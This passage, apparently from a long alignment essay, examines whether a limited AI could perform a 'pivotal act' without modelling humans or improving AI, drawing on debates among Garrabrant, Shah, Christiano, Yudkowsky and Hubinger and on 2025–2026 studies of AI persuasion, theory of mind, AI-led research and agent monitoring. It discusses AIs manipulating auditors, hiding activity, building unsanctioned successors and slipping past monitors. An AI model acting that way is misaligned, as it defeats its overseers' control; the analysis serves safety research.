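Their toy example is a sign error. Suppose developers mean to give an AGI a limited task but accidentally build one that pursues its objective without limit. If the objective is to solve puzzles, reversing the sign gives an AGI that tries to leave puzzles unsolved. If the objective is to satisfy human preferences, the reversed version tries to bring about what people most want to avoid. Both objectives could be disastrous, since an AGI that solves puzzles without limit might take resources people need to live, but only the AGI with an objective about human preferences would have a reason to make people suffer.

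Knowledge of people also makes manipulation easier. An AGI trying to hide its activity or break through its developers' security would benefit from knowing which mistakes they tend to make and which loopholes they might overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant add that only a small design change would turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses those models to manipulate them.

Even an AGI with correct values can be threatened from outside. If it cares about human welfare, a hostile group can threaten to hurt people unless the AGI complies. A puzzle-solving AGI would have no reason to respond to such a threat.

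Two further risks depend on how closely a model of a person resembles the person. A sufficiently detailed model might be conscious, and an AGI that ran and deleted thousands of such models could do great harm without affecting anyone outside the computer. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". A model of someone who pursues goals may also contain an unintended, unaligned part that pursues its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human models increase this second risk only slightly.

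The argument about audits and manipulation is the most relevant to a pivotal act, because operators have to judge plans they could not have made themselves. The sign error seems less likely in a task-directed AGI with no general objective about human welfare, though some developers might add such an objective as a precaution.

### Specifying a task without a model of people

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to get useful work out of an AI that does not understand people. Any explicit objective tends to leave out something people care about. An objective for the transit system might cover travel time and cost but not whether passengers have to stand for an hour. Researchers therefore often want the AI to work out what they mean, which requires it to model them.

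The alternative is for people, or AIs that don't model people, to turn useful tasks into precise technical ones. Kumar and Garrabrant call for research on this but do not offer a general method. They also warn that someone with an AI that could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom would still have to find a way to use it to bring about a good future.

Even a technical task contains some information about people, so an AI might learn about them from a task that never mentions them. The specification for a transit system has to include facts about its human passengers. Puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them, particularly if they are disguised versions of human problems. Kumar and Garrabrant present this as a remaining difficulty, since the amount of information can be small but probably not zero.

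An AI without human models may also perform worse. Developers would like to copy some kinds of thinking that people are good at, but what makes people good at them may be hard to separate from human preferences. A rival who accepts human models could then build a more capable system sooner.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their case decisive. They conclude that developers should decide early whether their AI will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all. They point out that almost all practical safety research in 2019 relied on human models, so the alternative had received little attention. Some results of that research might still apply if an algorithm supplied the feedback instead of a human.

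Some pivotal acts are much harder to specify than others. A transit system is a bad case for a behaviorist genie because its success depends on what passengers like. For a brain scanner, the developers could ask for measurements of living tissue to a specified accuracy and test the results against samples whose structure they already know. Deciding how accurately to copy a person would still require a view about what matters in a person, but people could decide this before giving the AI its task.

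### Following instructions without predicting the user

An AI that takes instructions has to interpret them. In the discussion under Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, Christiano doubted that an AI could interpret instructions well without being good at predicting its user. He saw little hope for a rule such as "do no harm" unless the AI could predict what the user would call harm.

He tried to show that an AI good at prediction could do without most human involvement. Given a genie that behaves safely as long as it consults a person, one could build a "pseudo-genie" that consults the person only occasionally. The rest of the time, it would predict what the person would say and act as if it had received that answer.

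Christiano's weaker claim was that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original genie would also have failed. His stronger claim was that, as long as the user behaves sensibly, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause a catastrophe. For example, the pseudo-genie would not predict an instruction that leads to the user's death, even without a subtle understanding of human values. He set aside one exception, in which the AI believes that it is in a simulation and that a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user.

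Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weaker claim, provided nothing else changed. A person who remembers answering 99 questions answers the hundredth differently from someone who sees only that question because an AI simulated the others. He also doubted that the AIs worth building first could reliably predict people at the most critical moments.

Yudkowsky objected to the stronger claim because a reasonable prediction can still be badly wrong. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the human will say "red" for the tenth, but it contains white balls. The AI's inference was sensible given its data, yet the human considers it an absurd mistake. Yudkowsky thought questions about values might work the same way, because earlier answers may not determine the next one.

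Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose that in each round of instructions, a user has a 1% chance of giving an important warning. An AI that always predicts the most likely response will be right in 99% of rounds, but it will never predict the warning. Over 100 independent rounds, there is a 63% chance that a real user would give the warning at least once. Yudkowsky expected Christiano's side to answer that a good predictor would take all the rounds into account. He replied that an AI with an incomplete understanding of people might not, and that there might be no last round at which the omission became obvious.

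Yudkowsky's alternative was a genie that could make a burrito without having to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI cooking on society. It could try not to affect anything needlessly, and report any large effects it expected so that the user could check them. It would avoid or report some harmless effects, but it would not need a complete account of harm. He warned that a careless version of this rule could lead an AI to rearrange the whole universe to minimise its impact.

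This exchange weakens the case for a behaviorist genie less than it seems to. Christiano showed that good predictions could replace a person's answers, but he did not show that an AI must predict them when the person is available. A project with months to complete one act can ask more questions than a company with millions of users. Christiano did identify a serious practical problem, though. If people have to consult other AIs to answer a question, and those AIs also need to ask people questions, the amount of human work can grow exponentially.

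The reports would also need careful design, because an AI has to know something about its reader to explain a surprising side effect clearly. The developers could greatly reduce how much it needs to know by requiring a fixed form that lists substances, quantities and places, but the form would have to cover effects that nobody foresaw when designing it.

### Whether oversight teaches the AI about people

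Christiano thought the behaviorist genie might become relevant one day, but was too improbable to work on while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and thought this would require either a very well-coordinated world or a very well-coordinated group that had taken over the world.

He also doubted that the limit made alignment much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI only as long as it never thought about people. He would see this as a frightening bug and a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in another way. He assumed that MIRI would agree.

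Garrabrant's later reasoning offers an answer to this. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that they make an AI harder to oversee. He thought that after 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people meant to help or manipulate them. A ban on all human modelling would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

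On this view, the limit is valuable even if something is deeply wrong with the AI, because any thoughts about its operators would be a warning sign that the developers might be able to detect. They could then stop the AI. This works only if they can read the AI's thoughts well enough to tell what it is thinking about.

Shah objected that the ban would also deprive developers of one of their best ways to make an AI safe, which is to reward it for its reasoning as well as its results. In physics, the results may have little to do with people, but people judge the reasoning, and an AI that learns to satisfy them will learn about them. If developers avoid this by judging only results, the AI may develop ways of thinking that nobody has examined.

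Garrabrant agreed that oversight has this effect, and he persuaded Shah during the conversation that judging the process gives an AI much more information about humans. Using made-up numbers to illustrate the difference, Shah suggested that a physics AI might get ten times as much information this way, while a sales or marketing AI, which has to know about people anyway, might get only 1% more.

They drew different conclusions because Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He thought the usual approach, which uses human feedback, was more than a hundred times as likely to work as a plan that avoided human models. Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, and he was not sure which was greater. He was satisfied with neither, so he wanted researchers to study both, and fewer were studying the one without human models. Shah agreed that it was worth steering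 AI towards physics and engineering and away from marketing.

Shah thought that an AI restricted to science would be the less risky choice if it was somewhat more capable than humans, since it could not plan to betray people without understanding them. He was much more worried about a far more capable version, which, if it had goals, might look for more resources in the outside world and quickly learn about the people there. Garrabrant did not want to rely on such a system forever. The minimality principle requires the AI to remain safe only until it has completed the pivotal act, so Shah's worry matters less if the act needs only a moderately superhuman AI.

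A participant in the discussion afterwards suggested that an AI with no knowledge of humans might still attack whoever was running it, if it understood agents in general. Garrabrant found this general knowledge less frightening than a model of humans, but still frightening. He did not know whether an AI could become very powerful without it. If powerful AIs do need it, preventing them from modeling human psychology would leave a large part of the danger in place.

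### Training on science alone

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar design called "STEM AI". Developers would train a neural network purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would then check that it was not modelling anything else by using transparency tools, which reveal some of what happens inside a network.

Hubinger did not think an AI's goals would be safe just because it did not model people. A sufficiently strong STEM AI would probably still have reasons to gain resources and resist interference. He hoped developers could keep it from considering anything beyond its technical problems, so that it would not act on these reasons. But an AI that thinks only about technical problems might still build another AI that thinks about everything else. Developers would also have to prevent it from searching for goals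 and plans internally, or make sure any such search covered only the immediate step.

Hubinger considered nanotechnology and protein folding possible uses, and thought the resulting advantage might be large enough to allow careful work on other kinds of AI. But a STEM AI could not help align those systems, because its own safety depends on not thinking about humans. It might also produce technology that helps people build dangerous AI faster. He suggested that work on copying human brains into computers could reduce this problem. Uploading researchers, a candidate pivotal act, is therefore a natural use for a STEM AI.

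Some narrow systems already don't model human minds. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Garrabrant to programs that play the board game Go. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. Garrabrant wondered whether developers could turn scientific questions into similar problems, with a simulation of physics in place of the rules. An audience member proposed asking an AI to extract as much information as possible from an arbitrary lump of biochemicals. That is close to what a brain scanner does, but Garrabrant didn't know how to get from such exercises to a reliable scanner.

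Training an AI without human text would be much harder. Human writing contains examples of people forming hypotheses, noticing mistakes and dividing problems into parts, and a language model can learn from them to do the same. Without them, the AI would have to discover general reasoning for itself. Shah compared this to rerunning evolution and expected learning from humans to be so much easier that developers would almost always prefer it.

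Avoiding human models has drawbacks, including for safety. If an AI invented its own way of reasoning, its thinking might be hard for people to follow, which would make the transparency tools Hubinger relies on less useful. Garrabrant accepted this risk but thought it might still be smaller than the risk from human models. He also thought developers could build in some known principles of good decision-making instead of searching blindly.

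A developer could instead filter human writing and keep only scientific papers and textbooks. This would cost less, but even a chemistry paper shows what its authors consider important, how they try to convince reviewers and which results surprised them. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI would be much less likely to develop models of humans if it learned in a computer-generated virtual world than if it learned from human text and video.

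### Persuasion by models trained on human writing

The most capable AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and some are already better than experts at changing people's minds in text conversations. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers are at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

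In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. For comparison, other people discussed a neutral topic. The researchers offered the most skilled human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion relative to the neutral conversation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement |
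|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues known 7 days ahead | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours, with the AI as a model | 9.7 points |

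The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

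When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the political positions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders who said they relied more on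 stories, the other person's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

These results suggest that an AI can be very persuasive without any special insight into its listener, which is a problem for the behaviorist genie. Even an AGI that knew nothing about psychology could give the developers of the transit system hundreds of plausible technical arguments, faster than they could check them, and they might accept a bad design as a result. The results also suggest a simple precaution, which is to limit how much an AI may write in support of its own designs and spend the time testing them instead.

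However, the experiments did not vary how much the models knew about people. The AI may have chosen its claims partly by working out what would convince each person, and a model without knowledge of people might have chosen less persuasive ones. In addition, the people it persuaded were survey participants discussing politics or charity, not engineers who suspected the AI might be deceiving them.

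### Models' reasoning about other minds

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, intentions and desires "theory of mind". A typical test is to predict what someone will do when they have a false belief, for example about where an object is. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models are more robust on such tasks when they work through the problem in writing before answering.

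A model that passes a test may still not use the ability when it would help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises research finding that AI agents often fail to work out when to consider another person's point of view. When their instructions are vague, they seldom ask for clarification and go ahead with confidence. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that models can persuade people without planning around what those people believe and want. This fits the finding that Hackenburg's persuaders succeeded by making many claims.

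This gap should not reassure a developer, because an agent that knows a great deal about people but rarely uses that knowledge may use it more with better training or a better harness. A behaviorist genie would lack that knowledge.

Two groups of researchers have interfered with theory of mind in models that were already trained. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) describes a method for finding the parameters that matter most to this ability. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters (70,000 in a model with 7 billion) significantly affected its theory of mind, but also disrupted its handling of context and impaired its understanding of language. This would be a serious drawback for a behaviorist genie, which would have to understand its instructions.

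*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a related experiment on open models from the Llama, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers switched off the units they had linked to social reasoning and measured how accuracy changed on other tasks, including some that tested general reasoning. They found evidence that theory of mind works together with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, if someone says "it's cold in here" and wants the window closed, a listener has to infer the request from what the speaker probably wants.

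This is some evidence for Christiano's suspicion that an AI needs to understand its user in order to follow instructions, at least when the instructions are in ordinary language. It matters less for an AI that receives its tasks as equations, simulations and measurements. The experiments damaged an ability in models that had already learned from human writing, so they do not show what a model that had never learned about people would be like.

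No published experiment appears to have removed a model's knowledge of human minds while keeping its ability in science. A useful experiment would train two models on the same scientific material and give only one of them text about people. The researchers would compare how well the models solved technical problems and how often their flawed designs got past human auditors. They would then let both models work with people and measure how quickly the one trained without text about people learned what its auditors wanted to see.

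## Whether an AI can do frontier science without improving AI

An AI that can design and train other AIs can build a successor without its own limits. Even if developers leave information about people out of its training data, cut it off from the internet and cap its computation, the successor can know about people, have internet access and exceed the cap. AI research ability, meaning the ability to design, train or speed up AI systems, including the system itself, is therefore the most valuable thing to leave out, provided the pivotal act can be done without it.

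An AI would also have reasons to use this ability in almost any job. Suppose an AI is developing a brain scanner, and its simulation of living tissue takes a month to run. It could look for better equations, write faster code, train a small neural network to approximate the simulation, borrow idle machines, or improve its own way of designing simulations. All of these are sensible engineering, and some are also AI research. The same options come up when the AI analyses images or plans a test. A single rule in its top-level goal would not cover every such occasion. Yudkowsky thinks designers would have to prevent growth in power throughout the system, and AI research is one form of that growth.

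### Self-improvement and building a successor

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes in more detail the kind of AI that one design for the behaviorist genie relies on. Such an AI might get its advantage from running on a very large cluster of computers, and the entry suggests that it might solve protein folding and build nanotechnology. Its dangerous capabilities would be much simpler to limit than a self-improving AI's, because the developers would not have to design limits that survive repeated changes to the program.

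An AI intended to do frontier science without improving AI might still improve it. Even if it could not change its own code, it might write a better reasoner as a separate program and consult it, much as people who couldn't edit their own brains to think the way they wanted invented calculators. Arbital's entry warns that catching this could require constant supervision, and that supervisors might still miss some cases.

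A commenter on the entry saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and AIs that help design other AIs, and thought engineers would rely on such tools more and more. The commenter argued that if developers can align this year's systems, letting those systems help design next year's doesn't make alignment significantly harder. The commenter also argued that if an AI builds a successor against its makers' wishes, they have already lost control of it, so the successor doesn't make the situation worse.

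The last step is unconvincing for a limited AI. A limited system gives its developers some chance of surviving an alignment mistake, and self-improvement can remove that chance. For example, developers may be able to switch off a misbehaving system that knows only materials science, but not a successor that also knows how to break into computers.

According to a reply in the same discussion, Yudkowsky treats AI-designed AI as a special danger because he expects AIs to be much better at making AI more capable than at aligning it. The reply's example was Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which managed some self-improvement but left all the problems of control to Lenat. The first commenter thought the argument might have some merit, because a computer can test whether a new AI performs better, but it may take a person to judge whether the AI is aligned. Still,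 the commenter saw no reason to conclude that AI would not help with alignment at all.

Later evidence supports the commenter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share that researchers closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So AI can help with a safety problem that has a numerical score, but this is little evidence about problems that only a person can judge.

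### What AI research shares with other sciences

AI research draws on mathematics, programming, experiment design, hardware and knowledge of machine learning, and other sciences need most of these too. The entries below are inferences from what the work involves.

| Part of AI research | Physics | Biology | Engineering | Could developers withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes, mostly statistics | Yes | No |
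| Programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only specialities, such as code for AI chips |
| Experiment design | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware | For instruments and large simulations | Little | Yes | Chip design and running clusters, if people do these |
| Knowledge of machine learning | As a tool | As a tool | As a tool | Mostly, if people supply finished tools |

AI research overlaps even more with other sciences when it is divided by activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses six phases drawn up by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, and a biologist's work includes all of them: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

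The best things to withhold are therefore facts and specialised skills, such as how to arrange a network's layers, which training data works best, how to keep a large training run stable, and how to write fast code for AI chips. An AI that designs molecular machines would rarely need them.

But AI research is unusually easy to start from nothing. An AI would eventually need a laboratory to rediscover a missing fact about a virus, but it could rediscover one about neural networks with only a computer, which a scientific AI probably already uses for simulations. It can also check its own progress by running each new program and seeing how well it performs. The basic idea isn't obscure either, since a student who fits a line to data by reducing the errors step by step has already done a very simple form of network training.

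Withholding even one part could still slow AI research considerably, as long as people have to supply that part. Suppose an AI does 90% of the work fifty times as fast as people, while people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The whole process runs about 8.5 times as fast as before, and it can't exceed ten times the original speed however fast the AI becomes. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it because human code review has become a bottleneck there. The limit disappears if the AI learns to do the remaining 10% as well.

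### Predictors of one thing

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is about as far from AI research as a powerful scientific AI can be. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its output is a set of positions, so it cannot write a training program or propose an experiment. Its makers may have learned something useful about neural networks while building it, but AlphaFold cannot apply that knowledge.

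A narrow system may still improve AI if its one subject is useful for AI. Google DeepMind also built AlphaTensor, which specialised in finding faster ways to multiply matrices. Matrix multiplication is a small part of mathematics, but neural networks use it for most of their computation, so a better method could speed up almost every large AI. A developer therefore has to consider what people could do with a system's answers, as well as how few subjects it covers.

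With specialised predictors, people would still have to do much of the work of a pivotal act. For a brain scanner, one predictor might model how tissue absorbs heat and another how a protein responds to light, but people would still have to invent the scanner. This is safe only if they can invent it in time.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is more flexible, because it searches for computer programs that solve whatever problem its user sets. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, it keeps a population of candidate programs. A language model modifies some of the better ones, an evaluator that the user typically supplies scores the results, and the process repeats with the best programs.

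Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system rediscovered the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions, a new record. The system also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969 required.

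AlphaEvolve also improved the AI it runs on. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose programs, and it sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. If this means the routine did 23% more work per hour, it had taken up only about 5% of training time, so no speed-up of the routine could have saved more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip, and that its scheduling method recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

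Google reported these figures for its own system. They describe real but modest self-improvement, in which people chose every target and decided whether to use the results.

The following year, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described uses in many other fields, and in several of them the scientific gain came from better machine learning. In genomics, AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. For power grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to more than 88%. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make machine learning models of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast. By contrast, AlphaEvolve produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs without improving a neural network.

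If all machine learning had been forbidden, the scientists would therefore have missed some of these gains. The skills also transfer easily to other kinds of models. A system that can speed up a model of atoms may be able to speed up a language model, and the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

AlphaEvolve suits the minimality principle in one respect, because its users have to define what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A project could permit only programs that score brain scanner parts, and the search would then have no way to measure progress on Gemini. But this restricts only access. The language model inside still contains knowledge about AI, and someone could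 put it in a harness that lets it write its own scoring programs.

### General models

General language models can now make discoveries too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture, by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, had been open since 2008. The start-up's research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, so Clark has a stake in the result.

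Anthropic tests each new model on one part of AI research by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not represent a real speed-up in training. Google's 1% saving, on code that experts had already worked on, better indicates how much one such improvement can save in practice.

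A model's skill at choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour during an investigation, and asked models what they would have done instead. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

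Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders cannot check.

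OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among the tasks it completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half required people to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produced.

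The best independent evidence covers work with no fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

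The agents did all the engineering, including repairing their computing environment and running hundreds of experiments, though most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the experiment. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

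Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, they had thought about those questions for months, and neither paper was borderline.

| What was measured | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small AI | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Anthropic, on its own models |
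| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, from its own records |
| Well-defined research tasks | "Research intern" achieved; people intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | OpenAI, on its own systems |
| Two open-ended AI research questions | All engineering done, both papers rejected | Kirgis and colleagues, with the original authors as graders |

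The results are fairly consistent. Current models are very good at improving a metric someone else has chosen, but much worse at deciding which question to ask and when to give up on an answer. How much this weakness protects against models speeding up AI development depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so models could speed up AI a great deal without good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

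Current models' weak research judgement also offers little reassurance to a project that wants a pivotal act. Inventing a brain scanner requires someone to choose questions and abandon dead ends, just as AI research does. The project can use a model that lacks this judgement if people supply it. Otherwise, developers have to give the AI one of the main abilities that current models still need to become good AI researchers.

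### Present systems and inseparable abilities

Current general models are good at both science and AI research, but their makers never tried to separate the two. Companies train them on text that includes machine learning papers and code. They then work hard to make the models good at programming, which customers pay for and the companies' own AI researchers use every day. This training is likely to make the models good at AI research.

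Anthropic expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. This may be right, but the minimality principle depends on how well skills from the rest of science transfer to AI research. Someone who has learned AI research has learned mathematics, programming and experiment design, which are all useful in biology, while a biologist who moved to AI research would have more to learn.

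Yudkowsky does not claim that the abilities are inseparable in principle. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, one could even write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. His claim is about the methods that people have now and the little time they will have to find better ones. An experiment with present methods could therefore test it:

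1. Train two models from scratch on the same mathematics, physics, biology and general programming. Give only one of them text and code about machine learning, and give the other the same amount of additional scientific text.
2. Check that both do equally well in science, including on unpublished questions that scientists grade as Kirgis's reviewers did.
3. Give both models AI research tasks, some with a fixed score and some open-ended, and measure the gap.
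4. Give the model without machine learning knowledge a computer, but no books on the subject. Measure the time *τ* it needs to catch up by experiment.
5. Repeat all this with larger models.

The trend in *τ* matters more than the first gap. If *τ* stays long as the models become better scientists, the abilities are separable enough for a project to finish its work before the AI becomes a good AI researcher. Withholding the knowledge will not help for long if *τ* shrinks quickly. Suppose *τ* is 64 days for the smallest model and halves with each increase in size. After five increases it is only two days, and a pivotal act would probably need a still more capable system.

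A cheaper experiment could use an existing model. Researchers would give one copy extra training in science and another copy an equal amount in AI research, then calculate

transfer = gain in AI research from science training ÷ gain in AI research from AI research training

A value near 1 would mean that the two abilities are effectively one skill, while a value near 0 would mean that developers could improve one without the other. But existing models already know a lot about machine learning, so a low value would not prove that a model could do frontier science without that knowledge. A high value would be more informative, because it would mean that even training only on science makes a model better at improving AI.

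Both experiments would have to use models too weak to be dangerous, so their results might not hold for an AGI. Step 4 in particular would be reckless with a very capable model, because it deliberately lets the model learn AI research.

### Withholding knowledge of machine learning

Researchers have tested filters on text about biology and medicine, and developers could apply the same filters to text about machine learning. Deciding what to filter out would be difficult, because a statistics textbook teaches methods used in both biology and machine learning, and a modern biology paper may describe training a neural network.

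The AI could still use machine learning without understanding it. People could give it a finished protein predictor that takes a sequence and returns a shape, but withhold the code and any means of training a new one. The AI could not then improve the predictors as AlphaEvolve did, so people would have to do that work separately.

Details that researchers found by trial and error, such as which data mixture works best in a very large training run, should stay missing longest, as long as the AI cannot run the many expensive experiments needed to rediscover them.

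Limiting the AI's models of minds, as in a behaviorist genie, would help less. Arbital claims only that this makes self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". An engineer can often make a program faster by timing it and trying changes, without understanding what it does, and an AI might do the same with a neural network.

### Denying access to compute and to the system's own code

A project can keep the AI's weights and source code on machines the AI cannot read. This prevents it from editing or copying itself directly, but it could still train a successor from scratch if it had enough compute.

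The project could deny the AI compute for training other AIs, but a scientific AI needs computers for its simulations. Large simulations and training runs can use the same chips and much the same arithmetic, so someone monitoring only how busy the chips were might not be able to tell them apart. A stricter project could let the AI choose only the inputs to simulation programs that people had written. The AI could then vary the temperature of a simulated piece of tissue, but it could not submit its own programs. This would also prevent it from writing better simulations, which the pivotal act might require.

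A project that lets the AI write programs would have to check them. Anthropic already screens every action its research agents take before it happens. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Screening on this scale is therefore possible, but the figures don't show how many dangerous actions the monitor missed, or whether it would recognise AI research in the middle of legitimate scientific programming.

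The project's staff also have to avoid improving AI themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI required stricter security for work with its Astra model, and the compute it allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Its researchers offset about 85% of that fall by using more compute to train and test other models. OpenAI concludes that discussions of the pace of AI should also cover how compute is reused when new controls prevent one use of it. Similarly, a pivotal project could forbid its AI to build a successor, but its staff could still use the spare compute to build one.

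### Specialised training and an exception for biology

Specialised training is the strictest barrier, because the AI never becomes a general system. In his 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. But he said that if he could write any laws he liked, he might make a single exception for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train these systems on text from the internet or "to the level where they start talking or planning".

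These conditions rule out most of what AI research needs. A system that cannot plan could not organise a series of experiments on new networks, and one that has never seen the internet would have no papers or code to start from. Such a system would resemble AlphaFold more than Claude. It would not carry out a pivotal act by itself, but people could use its predictions. Yudkowsky hoped that biological AI might help make people more intelligent, giving them a better chance of solving alignment.

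He was ready to drop the exception if it complicated the ban at all. He gave no detailed reason in the article, but the exception would clearly make the ban harder to enforce. A biology model may need the same chips as a language model, so a company allowed to train one would have the equipment to train the other. Inspectors would have to examine the training data and the finished system, and decide when a model that predicts experimental results has begun to plan experiments.

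## Whether a limited system could be built before general ones

If governments do not stop large training runs, a project that builds a limited AI has to compete with laboratories building general ones. The project may finish too late for its AI to end the danger. The project also needs money to build a system that can't do most of what customers want.

### A timing model

Let *f* be the number of months the project needs to reach the capability floor of its pivotal act, *m* the number of months it spends on limits, and *r* the number of months its rivals need to build a dangerous general AI. The project finishes first if

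*f* + *m* < *r*

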